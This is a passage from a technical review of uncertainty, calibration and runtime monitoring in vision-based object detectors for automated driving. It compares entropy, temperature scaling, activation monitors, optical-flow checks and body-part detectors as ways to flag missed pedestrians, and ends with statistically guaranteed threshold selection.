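Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this scaling effect can make a network almost completely certain about inputs unlike its training data. ReLU is a function, common in neural networks, that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLU and the usual convolution and pooling layers divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every raw score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

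Suppose someone takes an input $x$ and multiplies all its values by a growing factor $\alpha$. Since there are only finitely many regions and each is convex, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on the raw scores are

$$f(\alpha x)=\alpha Vx+a$$

where the matrix $V$ and the constants $a$ belong to that region. The gaps between the scores grow in proportion to $\alpha$, so the highest probability approaches 1 and the entropy approaches zero. If $Vx$ is (2, 0, 0) and $a$ is zero, for example, the entropy is 0.96 bits at $\alpha=1$, 0.26 bits at $\alpha=2$ and about 0.001 bits at $\alpha=5$.

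The theorem holds for almost every direction $x$, provided that no two rows of $V$ are identical. If two rows were identical, the raw scores of those two classes would always differ by the same amount, which Hein and colleagues consider very unlikely in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by a constant $T$, does not prevent the effect, because the input only has to move further out to reach the same confidence. Some other classifiers avoid the effect. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its distance from the training examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

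The theorem doesn't directly apply to camera images, because it requires inputs that can grow without bound and pixel values stay between 0 and 1. It also doesn't cover transformer detectors such as DETR, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

Hein and colleagues therefore also tested image classifiers. They scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixels back to the valid range. Across four networks, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images still received a confidence above 95%. Their results on ordinary photographs are more relevant to driving, because road scenes don't look like random noise. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers. Confidence separated the two sets of images with an AUROC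 of 0.85, but 80% is still too high for images that belong to none of the classes the network was trained on.

They then trained the network to give every class equal probability on noise images. Its average confidence dropped from 83% to 10% on noise, the minimum for ten classes, and from 80% to 26% on house numbers. It stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, which contains other everyday objects and looks much like the training data. An unfamiliar object on a road is probably closer to the CIFAR-100 case, since the rest of the scene looks normal.

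### Training rewards extreme scores

Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct class. If the first class is correct, doubling the raw scores (2, 0, 0) lowers the loss from 0.24 to 0.04. If another class is correct, doubling raises the loss from 2.24 to 4.04. Doubling therefore lowers the average loss as long as fewer than about 10% of predictions like this are wrong. A large network may classify its training images almost perfectly, so training keeps increasing the scale of the scores. The network makes more mistakes on new images, and the large scores make those mistakes look too certain.

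A network's predictions can become more accurate during training while its uncertainty estimates become less accurate. In *Can We Trust You?*, Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019) trained a LiDAR car detector that also predicts how uncertain its box positions are. The position error fell throughout training, but after epoch 65 (65 passes through the training data), the predicted uncertainties matched the actual errors less and less well. They note that other researchers had found a similar pattern in class probabilities.

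Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues introduced with RetinaNet, has the opposite tendency. It multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1-p)^\gamma$, usually with $\gamma=2$, so that the many easy background candidates do not dominate training. At $p=0.9$, this factor reduces the loss to a hundredth, so raising an already high score reduces the loss very little. Suppose 95% of candidates with a certain appearance are pedestrians. Cross-entropy is lowest at a score of 0.95, while focal loss is lowest at about 0.75, leaving aside the class weights that RetinaNet also uses. With focal loss, the binary entropy is then 0.81 bits instead of 0.29, although the detector would be right just as often. An entropy threshold chosen for a detector trained with one loss is therefore unlikely to suit a detector trained with the other.

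#### Background is also something the network learns

Training gives the background label to every candidate that matches no annotation. This includes road, sky and walls, but also unannotated people and any object outside the list of classes. The network therefore learns "background" as a very broad category. The pedestrian score and the entropy can both be low because the network has recognised asphalt, or because an unfamiliar object resembles background more than any of the object classes.

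Whether a detector is overconfident can depend on whether its probabilities are measured before or after post-processing. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that before post-processing, Faster R-CNN's probabilities for object classes such as giraffe were too low and its background probabilities were too high. After post-processing, the object probabilities were too high and the background probabilities too low. The usual evaluation covers only reported detections and ignores background predictions. An engineer could therefore notice the overconfident detections but not that the discarded candidates, where most missed objects are, were too confidently classified as background.

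#### Suppressed duplicates in transformer detectors

In DETR-type detectors, a low score can also mean that another prediction is responsible for the object. Park and colleagues derived the score that training favours. Let $P$ be the probability that the training algorithm pairs a certain prediction with the object, and let $w$ be the weight of the "no object" loss, typically 0.1. The best probability for "some object" is then

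$$p^*=\frac{P}{P+w(1-P)}$$

For a single clear pedestrian, this gives the following values:

| Chance of being paired with the pedestrian | Best pedestrian probability | Binary entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.44 bits |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.00 bits |
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.44 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.08 bits |

The last row describes a typical duplicate. Its box may fit the pedestrian well, and there may be no doubt that she is there, but its score is close to zero because another prediction is almost always paired with her. Park and colleagues contrast this with a genuinely ambiguous object, such as a person depicted on a billboard, where a low score would be appropriate. A vehicle cannot distinguish the two cases from the score alone.

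The formula also explains some confident false positives. If two predictions are equally likely to be paired with the pedestrian, training pushes both scores towards 0.91. Only one can count as correct, so the other is a false positive with fairly low entropy. With equal weights ($w=1$), both would score 0.5 and have the maximum entropy. Real scores will differ because the derivation assumes one object and perfect training, but the near-zero scores that Park and colleagues measured for duplicates fit the formula.

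### Misplaced boxes and unfamiliar objects

Class entropy does not depend on the box coordinates, so a badly placed box can have very low entropy. Adjusting the class probabilities cannot reveal the mistake unless position errors are more common at certain scores. Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing*, points out that most leading detectors give no uncertainty for the box.

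A single entropy value also mixes ambiguity with ignorance, which the ensemble decomposition described earlier is meant to separate. Ambiguity usually raises entropy, but ignorance raises it only if the unfamiliar object resembles several classes about equally. If the object resembles just one class, entropy can be low because the network has no output that indicates the object is unfamiliar.

Valdenegro-Toro gives an example with Mask R-CNN, a version of Faster R-CNN that also outlines objects. In a photograph of food that had been converted to greyscale, the network labelled plates as persons with confidences of 77% and 81%. At 81%, the entropy is between 11% (0.70 bits) and 30% of the maximum for COCO's 80 classes plus background. It reaches 30% only if the remaining probability is spread evenly over all the other classes. The example shows that a detector can be fairly confident in a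 wrong label, but one photograph doesn't show how often this happens.

### Can calibration correct the scores?

Most calibration methods leave the detector unchanged and learn a correction from annotated images not used for training. Temperature scaling with $T=2$ halves the raw scores, so (4, 0, 0) becomes (2, 0, 0) and the entropy rises from 0.26 to 0.96 bits. Platt scaling multiplies the raw value $z$ of a sigmoid score by $a$ and adds a shift $b$, which gives a corrected score of $\sigma(az+b)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Isotonic regression can fit any step function that never decreases.

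In the LiDAR study by Feng and colleagues, the average gap between the class score and the observed share of correct cases was 0.109 before correction, 0.041 after temperature scaling and 0.005 after isotonic regression. The detector's scores were too high below 0.7 and too low above it. Temperature scaling can only move all scores away from 0.5 or all scores towards it, so if it corrects the rest, it moves those between 0.5 and 0.7 the wrong way. Isotonic regression does not have this restriction, but it needs more data. With only 0.4% of the calibration images, it deteriorated sharply, while temperature scaling still worked well.

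More flexible corrections can make scores overconfident. If the 40 highest-scoring detections in the calibration data are all correct, isotonic regression assigns a score of exactly 1 to later detections in that range. Their entropy is then zero, although 40 successes are still compatible with an error rate of about 7%. *CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark of calibration methods that is not specific to detectors, reports results consistent with this. Isotonic regression reduced the usual calibration error but on average worsened the log loss, which penalizes confident errors severely, and it ranked only 18th on that measure.

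#### The ranking stays the same

A calibrated score states a better probability, but finding errors depends on the order of the detections. Suppose a pedestrian detector reports two pedestrians and a signpost, and temperature scaling with $T=2$ corrects its scores:

| Detection | Score before | Entropy before | Score after | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| signpost (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.47 bits | 0.75 | 0.81 bits |
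| pedestrian (correct) | 0.80 | 0.72 bits | 0.67 | 0.92 bits |
| pedestrian (correct) | 0.60 | 0.97 bits | 0.55 | 0.99 bits |

The signpost has the lowest entropy both before and after the correction, so any threshold that rejects it also rejects both pedestrians. Every correction that always maps a higher score to a higher score preserves the order of the detections, so it cannot change the score's AUROC. Isotonic regression can map several different scores to the same value, which loses part of the order, but it cannot reverse it.

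Correcting the scores can change which candidate boxes have the highest entropy, even if the scores stay in the same order. Suppose half the boxes with a score of 0.3 are pedestrians, so the correction maps 0.3 to 0.5. Entropy then peaks at these boxes, and an alarm based on entropy would flag different boxes than before, possibly including more of the missed pedestrians. But an engineer could flag the same boxes by choosing a different range of the original score. With three or more classes, temperature scaling can also change the order of the entropies, but it adds no information about the image.

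Calibration is still useful. Planning software that weighs the risk of hitting someone against the risk of braking needs probabilities that match observed frequencies. Calibration also makes scores from different detectors easier to compare.

### Problems in measuring a detector's calibration

The reported benefits depend heavily on how researchers measure them. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) examines a common measure, which sorts detections into score ranges and averages the gap between each range's mean score and its share of correct boxes. The following figures are in percentage points.

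The usual evaluation includes only detections above a score of 0.30. Cal-DETR, a transformer detector whose training loss includes a calibration term, was the best method at that threshold, but temperature scaling was clearly better at every other threshold.

Many studies also put the simple methods at a disadvantage by fitting them to images from a different dataset than the one used for testing. When isotonic regression was fitted to Objects365 images, it increased the calibration error of a detector tested on COCO from 12.8 to 14.2. When it was fitted to held-out COCO images, it reduced the error to 1.3, compared with 8.7 for Cal-DETR. The baseline detectors also had problems. On Cityscapes, the standard Deformable-DETR had an error of 13.8, but researchers had trained it too briefly and on images that were too small. After longer training on larger images, its error was 2.9, slightly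 better than Cal-DETR's 4.0 with the same changes.

The standard measure also doesn't account for how well a box fits, only for whether its IoU meets the threshold. A detector gets a perfect result by scoring every correct detection 1 and every wrong one 0, so a box with an IoU of 0.48 should score 0. Kuzucu and colleagues prefer a score that matches the expected IoU. This would partly correct the problem that class scores don't reflect misplaced boxes. On Cityscapes, isotonic regression fitted to this goal reduced the average gap between score and IoU from 20.3 to 9.0.

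That improvement is smaller for individual boxes. The average gap is calculated over groups of detections, so scores that are too high and scores that are too low cancel out. When Kuzucu and colleagues compared each score with the IoU of its own box, the average difference fell only from 26.0 to 23.7. Feng and colleagues had already warned that such corrections do not guarantee better calibration for each detection. The per-box difference is more relevant to an alarm about one particular pedestrian.

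The usual calibration error ignores missed objects, so Park and colleagues propose averaging over annotated objects instead of detections. For each object, their measure averages the class probabilities of all retained boxes that overlap it sufficiently, then computes the squared difference between that average and the correct answer. In a detector with one class, a pedestrian with a single box at 0.9 adds an error of 0.01. If a suppressed duplicate at 0.02 also remains in the list, the error rises to 0.29. A pedestrian without any box adds the maximum error of 1. The measure is therefore useful for choosing a score threshold, but it needs annotations, so it cannot serve as an alarm.

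Matching boxes by IoU works poorly for very small people. If a person is 6 pixels wide, a box only 3 pixels to one side no longer counts as a match. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of infrared images from drones, argues that such labels mislead the network during training and that later rescaling cannot correct this. It replaces IoU with a measure of closeness that does not depend on object size. Pedestrians seen from a car are usually larger, so the effect should be weaker for them, except at long range.

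### Corrections that use more than the score

A detector can be perfectly calibrated on average and still be miscalibrated for particular groups of detections. Suppose that detections of near and distant pedestrians are equally common at a score of 0.7, and that 90% of the near ones and 50% of the distant ones are correct. Overall, 70% are correct, so a correction based on the score alone leaves the scores unchanged. A correction that also uses box size can change them to 0.9 for near pedestrians and 0.5 for distant ones. The entropies, both 0.88 bits before, become 0.47 bits and 1 bit respectively. The ranking improves in this case because box size adds information.

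*Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) tested corrections of this kind that use the score and the box's horizontal position, vertical position, width and height. Simple binning worked best when the correction used only the score. Smooth formulas did better with all five quantities, where even three bins for each give 243 combinations, many of which will contain few detections. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) also found that box size biases confidence. But correcting the bias barely changed the accuracy of two-stage detectors, and the gains tended to be smaller for larger and better networks.

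Relaxed softmax lets the network decide how far to trust each set of scores. Neumann, Zisserman and Vedaldi proposed it in 2018 for pedestrian detection and tested it on, among other data, NightOwls, which contains street scenes at night. The network has an additional output $\alpha(x)$ that multiplies the raw scores before softmax:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{\alpha(x)\,z_k}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha(x)\,z_j}}$$

The learned factor multiplies the raw scores, so it works like a temperature that varies from one candidate to the next. Suppose a dark shape has a raw pedestrian score of 3 and a clearly visible person has a score of 2, each compared with 0 for background. Ordinary softmax gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.88. If the network has learned to output a factor of 0.3 for dark shapes and 1 for clear ones, the probabilities become 0.71 and 0.88, and the visible person now ranks higher. Neumann and colleagues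 reported good calibration, which doesn't by itself show that the factor better separates correct detections from wrong ones. The factor also comes from the same network and training data as the scores. If the network's features don't distinguish an unusual image from ordinary ones, there is nothing to lower the factor.

### What an ensemble can and cannot correct

Separately trained networks often respond differently to unfamiliar images, and their disagreement raises the entropy of the averaged prediction even if each network's own prediction has low entropy. An ensemble can therefore reduce the false certainty that comes from the scale of one network's scores or from how it extrapolates. This also applies to the extreme inputs in the theorem by Hein and colleagues, but only if the networks predict different classes, which the theorem does not guarantee.

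An ensemble does little about the causes of low-entropy errors that all its members share. If the annotators left out people in wheelchairs, every network learned to treat people in wheelchairs as background. If the members are DETR networks, each suppresses its own duplicate predictions. The entropy of the averaged class probabilities also still does not account for the position of the box.

The evidence on ensembles differs by the kind of error. On COCO, the ensemble that Riedlinger and colleagues tested separated correct from wrong detections clearly better than the confidence score did. But Hein and colleagues cite a medical imaging study as evidence that ensembles, dropout and temperature scaling are unsuitable for recognising inputs unlike the training data. These findings are compatible because most wrong detections on COCO involve familiar kinds of objects, and separately trained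 networks are more likely to disagree about those than about unfamiliar inputs.

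## Which other signals reveal missed pedestrians?

An alarm for missed pedestrians can use signals other than class scores. Researchers have tried four: the activations inside the detector, detections in earlier frames or from a second camera, a separate network that looks at the same image, and visible body parts. Some of these signals reveal missed objects much better than confidence or dropout uncertainty does. But most tests involve traffic signs, cars or everyday photographs, and few measure missed pedestrians on a road.

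### Activations inside the detector

A detector may discard an object even though its inner layers responded strongly to it. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, used these responses to find missed traffic signs. Their detector, SSD, reported only signs scoring at least 0.5. The monitor marked patches of one SSD feature map where activations were high but SSD had reported nothing. For each patch, it took the highest activation in each of 4,640 channels from 33 feature maps. A small classifier used these values to classify each patch as a missed sign or background.

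The comparison included two baselines, both applied to boxes that SSD had rejected for their low scores. One was a classifier trained to recognise missed signs from the image inside the box. The other ran a sign classifier repeatedly with dropout and took low uncertainty as evidence of a sign. The table gives the precision of each method on Belgian street images when it finds 80% of the missed signs among its candidates:

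| Test images | Activation monitor | Classifier for rejected boxes | Dropout uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.0% | 49.0% | 28.9% |
| Simulated rain | 89.1% | 40.8% | 12.7% |
| Simulated fog | 76.5% | 26.0% | 9.0% |

In fog, about ten out of eleven alarms from the dropout baseline would be false. Lowering SSD's score threshold could not replace a monitor either. SSD missed 25% of the signs in normal images and 60% in fog, and it would have had to report every candidate to bring the fog figure back down to 25%.

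The dropout baseline was weak, though. Its classifier had learned only three groups of signs and no background class, so it had to assign every background patch to one of the three. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about the entropy of the detector's own scores. The 80% also excludes missed signs without a high-activation patch, because the monitor has no candidate for them. Such misses could be more common with pedestrians than with traffic signs, which are rigid and designed to stand out, unlike a person in dark clothes.

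#### Judging the whole frame

Other monitors predict whether a frame contains an error, without locating it. *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub) trains a classifier to predict when a frame's mean average precision (mAP) falls below a critical value. mAP measures detection accuracy, and missed, wrong and misplaced boxes all lower it. The classifier's inputs are the mean, maximum and standard deviation of every channel in the backbone's last layer.

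They tested the monitor with Faster R-CNN on people and cars. The baselines were the mean confidence of all boxes scoring above 0.5 and the number of such boxes. With the larger of two backbones, the AUROC values were:

| Signal | KITTI | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence (low means error) | 0.358 | 0.665 |
| Number of boxes | 0.110 | 0.363 |
| Activation monitor | 0.846 | 0.795 |

The activation monitor clearly beats confidence, which does worse than chance on KITTI. The number of boxes has an AUROC of only 0.110 on KITTI, but reversing that signal would give 0.890, which is better than the activation monitor. This is probably because one error lowers the mAP more in a frame with few objects. On BDD100K, the reversed count would reach only 0.637, so the activations there must contain information beyond the number of boxes.

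A low mAP is also a poor indicator of a missed pedestrian. If the detector finds nine of ten pedestrians and every car, with no false detections, the average precision is about 0.9 for people and 1 for cars. The mAP is then about 0.95, so the monitor should not raise a warning. Rahman and colleagues report that the monitor warned of only 66% of frames on KITTI and 52% on BDD100K even when the mAP did fall below the critical value.

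Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024), in *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, avoided this problem by counting a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one object. Their detectors use LiDAR data, and their monitor is a network that reads whole activation maps instead of a few statistics per channel. They found that earlier layers were more informative than the last one:

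| Input to the monitor | KITTI (PointPillars) | nuScenes (CenterPoint) |
|---|---|---|
| Channel statistics, last layer | 0.600 | 0.732 |
| Activation maps, last layer | 0.804 | 0.892 |
| Activation maps, middle layer | 0.837 | 0.933 |
| Processed LiDAR data and both layers | 0.831 | 0.929 |

These are again AUROC values, and the baselines did not include confidence. The combined version takes about 2 milliseconds on a graphics card. On KITTI, it flags 79% of the frames with a miss, but also 29% of the frames without one.

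Yatbaz and colleagues later measured 0.704 with TRIM for the same detector and dataset, well below 0.933, even though TRIM follows activations over several frames. However, the two tests differ in both the monitor and the definition of a miss. The 2024 test counts objects all around the car and requires an IoU above 0.7, while the later one counts only road users in the corridor ahead. A monitor can therefore do well on the 2024 test just by recognising crowded scenes, which is much less useful for deciding whether to brake.

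In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) applied the idea of combining layers to camera detectors. Their monitor averages the activations in each of four backbone layers and learns how much weight to give each layer. With Faster R-CNN, it reached an AUROC of 0.842 on KITTI and 0.716 on BDD100K, compared with 0.735 and 0.701 for the baseline. They describe this baseline as using only confidence scores, but elsewhere they cite its source as a method based on activations. The comparison therefore does not show how much activations add beyond confidence scores. The gain on BDD100K is also small.

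#### Comparing the detector with a general image network

A monitor that uses only the detector's activations depends on features that may be poor. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) adds features from DINO, an image network that learned general visual features without annotations. The monitor converts the activations of the detector YOLOv8 into a list of 64 numbers and does the same with DINO's output. Training makes the two lists similar for images in which YOLOv8 finds every person, and dissimilar for images in which it misses someone. The monitor raises an alarm when the similarity is too low.

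On COCO, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of all people. It found 84.5% of the people in images that the monitor accepted with its threshold set for 5% false alarms. Three standard methods that detect unfamiliar activations reached only 65.1% to 65.5%, hardly better than accepting every image. A classifier that used DINO without the detector's activations reached 69.1%. Evidently, an unusual image does not necessarily contain a missed person, and the monitor needs information about the detector to predict its misses.

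The rise to 84.5% comes from rejecting images, not from finding more people. Rejecting a few crowded images can remove many misses at once. A car cannot skip a frame, so it would need a safe response to each rejection, quite possibly on the busiest streets. The share of people found in accepted images also fell sharply on unusual kinds of image, averaging 34.2% over the six domains of COCO-O, which are mostly drawings, paintings and similar artwork. It was 71.4% for images with rain, snow or fog.

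### Earlier frames and second views

A pedestrian whom the detector found a moment ago is usually still there. Trackers, which link detections across frames, already use this to bridge short gaps. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle, the tracker drops the vehicle after nine successive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. An alarm based on earlier frames is most useful if it comes before the tracker drops the object.

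*A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection*, by Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, proposes such an alarm, called c-flow. It uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each point in the image has moved since the previous frame. For each recent frame, c-flow takes the median horizontal flow inside the pedestrian's box. It then fits a straight line to these values and measures how far they deviate from it. A sudden deviation may mean that something has partly hidden the pedestrian. The score combines the total deviation $\varepsilon$ with the latest change in the length of the box's diagonal, $\Delta d$:

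$$\text{c-flow}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta d}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and both quantities are normalised first. A score near 1 should indicate a credible detection and a score near 0 a likely miss. The paper defines $\varepsilon$ as the plain sum of the deviations, but that sum is always zero for an ordinary least-squares line, so the calculation presumably uses their absolute values.

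If the detector reports no box in the current frame, c-flow estimates the pedestrian's position by extending the path of the upper left corner of earlier boxes in a straight line and keeping the last width and height. This requires at least two detections among the last five frames. c-flow then measures the optical flow inside the estimated box, but doesn't use the flow to position it.

Lyssenko and colleagues tested c-flow with RetinaNet on 142 pedestrian tracks from Argoverse, a driving dataset. Seventeen tracks included a poor or missing detection in a critical situation. With a threshold of 0.3, c-flow flagged all misses within one second of a possible collision and 94% of those between one and two seconds before it. It wrongly flagged at most 2% of the correct detections in these intervals.

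These figures are better than those of any activation monitor, but they come from an easier test. The calculation used the annotated box for missed pedestrians and the detector's own box for detected ones, so some of the separation could come from the difference between the boxes. A second test, which produced the correlation of 0.83 mentioned earlier, replaced the annotated boxes with extrapolated ones. The score still flagged about 97% of the misses it had flagged with annotated boxes.

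The second test is closer to real driving but covers only missed pedestrians. In traffic, a track also ends when someone walks behind a van or out of the picture. The extrapolated box then covers the van or empty pavement, where the flow may well change suddenly. Lyssenko and colleagues did not measure how many false alarms this would cause, and they did not compare c-flow with confidence or entropy. They examined 35 correct detections with low scores and found 14 badly placed boxes, 12 distant pedestrians and 9 partly hidden ones.

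Two cameras can provide a similar check. *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a method by Ramanagopal and colleagues that looks for objects detected in only one of two similar images. These can be successive frames or the left and right images of a stereo camera. A classifier with 11 input features then separates real misses from other disagreements. The method cannot flag a pedestrian that the detector misses in both images. Such double misses are quite likely with a stereo camera because its two images are almost the same.

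### A second network that looks for misses

Yang and colleagues argue that fixed rules about missed objects will always be incomplete. They checked the usual explanations for why two detectors missed objects, such as the object being small, partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the image. More than 28% of the missed objects fitted none of these explanations.

They therefore trained a second network to find the misses directly in the camera image. To create the training data, they ran a trained detector on annotated images and kept only the objects it had missed. The second network learned to draw boxes around these objects and to ignore those the detector had found. The method requires no access to the detector's layers or scores, so it could work with a camera that has a built-in detector.

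On KITTI, the network found 88.1% of the missed cars, and 82.0% of its boxes were correct. The experiments included no pedestrians and no comparison with an uncertainty measure. The set-up also favoured the second network in two ways:

- The detector had learned from the everyday photographs of Pascal VOC, while the second network had learned from KITTI. It may have found the missed cars mainly because it knew what cars in KITTI images look like.
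- Every image in the test set contained at least one missed car. The precision of 82.0% therefore does not include false alarms in images where the detector had found everything.

A test on nuScenes is more convincing, because the second network had not been trained on it and the images were not selected for misses. Adding the second network's boxes to the detector's output raised the F1 score by 8.2%. That is useful, but an ordinary second car detector trained on KITTI might have achieved the same. Without a comparison to such a detector, it is unclear whether the network learned anything about the first detector's weaknesses.

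### Body parts without a person

A second detector is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, tried to achieve this by training the second detector to recognise eight classes of body parts, including heads, hands and lower legs. If it finds a part that no person box sufficiently covers, the monitor reports a missed person. The opposite check looks for person boxes without any body parts and is meant to find wrong detections.

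Schwaiger and colleagues compared this with a monitor that used a second ordinary person detector. On 11,691 COCO images, the two monitors produced the following alarms for missed people:

| Main detector | Images with a missed person | Correct / false alarms, second person detector | Correct / false alarms, body-part detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 3,885 | 373 / 55 | 1,698 / 495 |
| YOLOX | 3,221 | 646 / 110 | 1,283 / 228 |
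| Cascade R-CNN | 3,903 | 132 / 20 | 1,651 / 440 |

With Cascade R-CNN, the second person detector caught only 3% of the images with a missed pedestrian, while the body-part detector caught 42%. Two person detectors trained on the same images evidently overlook many of the same people, which is also the main weakness of using ensemble disagreement as an alarm. The body-part detector raised a false alarm in 3% to 6% of the images without a missed pedestrian.

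The comparison uses one threshold setting for each detector. The second person detector raised far fewer alarms, and a lower score threshold would have made it catch more misses but also raise more false alarms. The Matthews correlation coefficient accounts for both kinds of error. It is 1 when alarms and errors agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than chance. Across all detectors and two datasets, the coefficient was 0.13 to 0.34 with the second person detector and 0.37 to 0.49 with body parts. A single network that learned people and body parts together did best, at 0.46 to 0.55, and needs less computation than two networks.

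The opposite check worked poorly. With separate networks, its coefficient was between 0.17 and 0.36, not clearly better than the second person detector's. Joint training helped more here, because it reduced the number of images with a wrong detection by up to half before any monitor intervened.

The main detectors were not very good on these images, which probably made their misses easier to find. YOLOX had an average precision of 98.5% on validation images from its own training dataset but 41.0% on COCO. The test also included only images with people whose boxes cover at least 2,247 pixels, such as a box 30 pixels wide and 75 pixels tall. In the CityPersons images that Feifel and colleagues used, a pedestrian 75 pixels tall is about 56 metres away and has a head only about ten pixels high, so the method probably becomes unreliable well before that distance.

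#### Checking a rule inside the detector

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks*, look for body parts in the person detector's activations. They attach a very small model to one of the detector's layers for each of five body parts: eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle. Each model estimates, for every pixel, how strongly the activations indicate its body part. The detector stays unchanged, but training the small models requires images with annotated body parts.

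The monitor then checks the rule that a body part implies a person. Since the detector's outputs are numbers between 0 and 1, Schwalbe and colleagues use fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true. Let $b$ be the truth value of "this pixel belongs to a body part" and $q$ that of "this pixel belongs to a detected person". In one of their versions, the rule has the truth value $1-b+bq$, and the alarm value is the remainder:

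$$M=1-(1-b+bq)=b\,(1-q)$$

For a pixel on an arm with $b=0.8$, the alarm value $M$ is 0.08 if a person box with a score of 0.9 covers the pixel, and 0.8 if no person box does. Unlike binary entropy, $M$ is therefore highest when the detector's person score is zero, as long as its inner layers still respond to the arm.

On COCO, the alarm value identified the pixels of missed people with an AUROC of 0.83 for the detectors Mask R-CNN and 0.85 for EfficientDet. For whole images, its AUROC was only about 0.63 and 0.70, respectively. The pixel task includes large areas of easy background, while a single misleading patch is enough to trigger an alarm for a whole image. Fuzzy logic contributed little, since a version with yes-or-no values had almost the same AUROC. Schwalbe and colleagues did not test entropy or confidence as an alarm.

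The quality of the small models limits the method. Even at the best threshold, the areas they marked as wrists had an IoU of only 0.15 to 0.18 with the annotated wrists. Some marked areas also extended beyond the edge of a correctly detected person, which caused false alarms. Looking through the images with the strongest rule violations still revealed, for example, that EfficientDet sometimes missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, so engineers know what kind of training images to add.

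### Which pedestrians each signal would miss

Each of these methods depends on a certain kind of evidence, and some pedestrians do not provide it:

| Signal | Main requirements | A pedestrian it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | access to internal layers; annotated examples of misses | someone whose activations look like background |
| c-flow | video, optical flow and two recent detections | someone who steps out from behind a van and has not been detected before |
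| Disagreement between two images | successive frames or a stereo camera | someone the detector misses in both images |
| Second network | annotated examples of the detector's misses | someone unlike the people in these examples |
| Body parts | annotated body parts; sufficiently large people | someone far away or almost completely hidden |

Another method can fill some of these gaps. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, c-flow has no earlier boxes to use, but a body-part detector may recognise her head before the person detector finds her. If an umbrella then hides her body parts, c-flow may already have the two detections it needs. Darkness and distance are harder to compensate for, because they weaken the activations, the optical flow and the outlines of body parts at the same time.

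Responding when any one of several alarms goes off also increases false alarms. If two independent alarms each go off in 5% of harmless frames, at least one will go off in almost 10%. Requiring both to go off would reduce this to 0.25%, but would miss every pedestrian that only one of them can detect.

Entropy could still help as an additional input, especially for pedestrians with middling candidate scores. Rahman and colleagues used dropout uncertainty only as a method to compare with their traffic sign monitor, and Yang and colleagues left the uncertainty of their second network for later work. A direct test would compare a meta-classifier trained on activations and the number of reported boxes with one that also receives the entropy of the discarded candidates.

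## Does an uncertainty threshold still work when conditions change?

An entropy alarm, a filter on box variance and a meta-classifier all need a threshold, which engineers choose using recorded data. Most of the results so far come from tests on the same dataset used to choose the threshold, but in a car the threshold also has to work in rain, in darkness and on unfamiliar streets. Statistical methods can guarantee that a threshold keeps an error rate below a limit, but only for data like those used to choose it. In new conditions, the error rate can exceed the limit even if the indicator separates correct from wrong detections as well as before.

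### Selecting a threshold with a guarantee

Suppose an engineer wants to filter detections so that, on average, at most 10% of those left in a frame are wrong. She could try a hundred thresholds on annotated recordings and keep the loosest one that meets the limit. With only a few hundred frames, that threshold may have met the limit by luck.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, solve this by treating each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. The null hypothesis is that the threshold's true error rate exceeds the limit $\alpha$. If the average error on $n$ recorded frames is $\hat R$, a valid p-value for this hypothesis is

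$$p=\min\left\{e^{-n\,h(\min(\hat R,\alpha),\,\alpha)},\; e\cdot P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha)\le\lceil n\hat R\rceil\big)\right\}$$

with $h(a,b)=a\ln\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$. Here $\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha)$ is the number of errors in $n$ independent trials with error probability $\alpha$. The candidate passes if $p$ is at most $\delta$, the error probability that the engineer accepts, often 5%. With a limit of 10%, an average error of 7% on 1,000 frames gives a p-value below 0.01, so the candidate passes. The same 7% on 200 frames gives about 0.25, and the candidate fails.

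Testing a hundred candidate thresholds, each at the 5% significance level, would accept some whose true error rate is too high. One remedy is to test them in a fixed order, starting with the strictest, and stop at the first failure. The last threshold that passed then has a true error rate of at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

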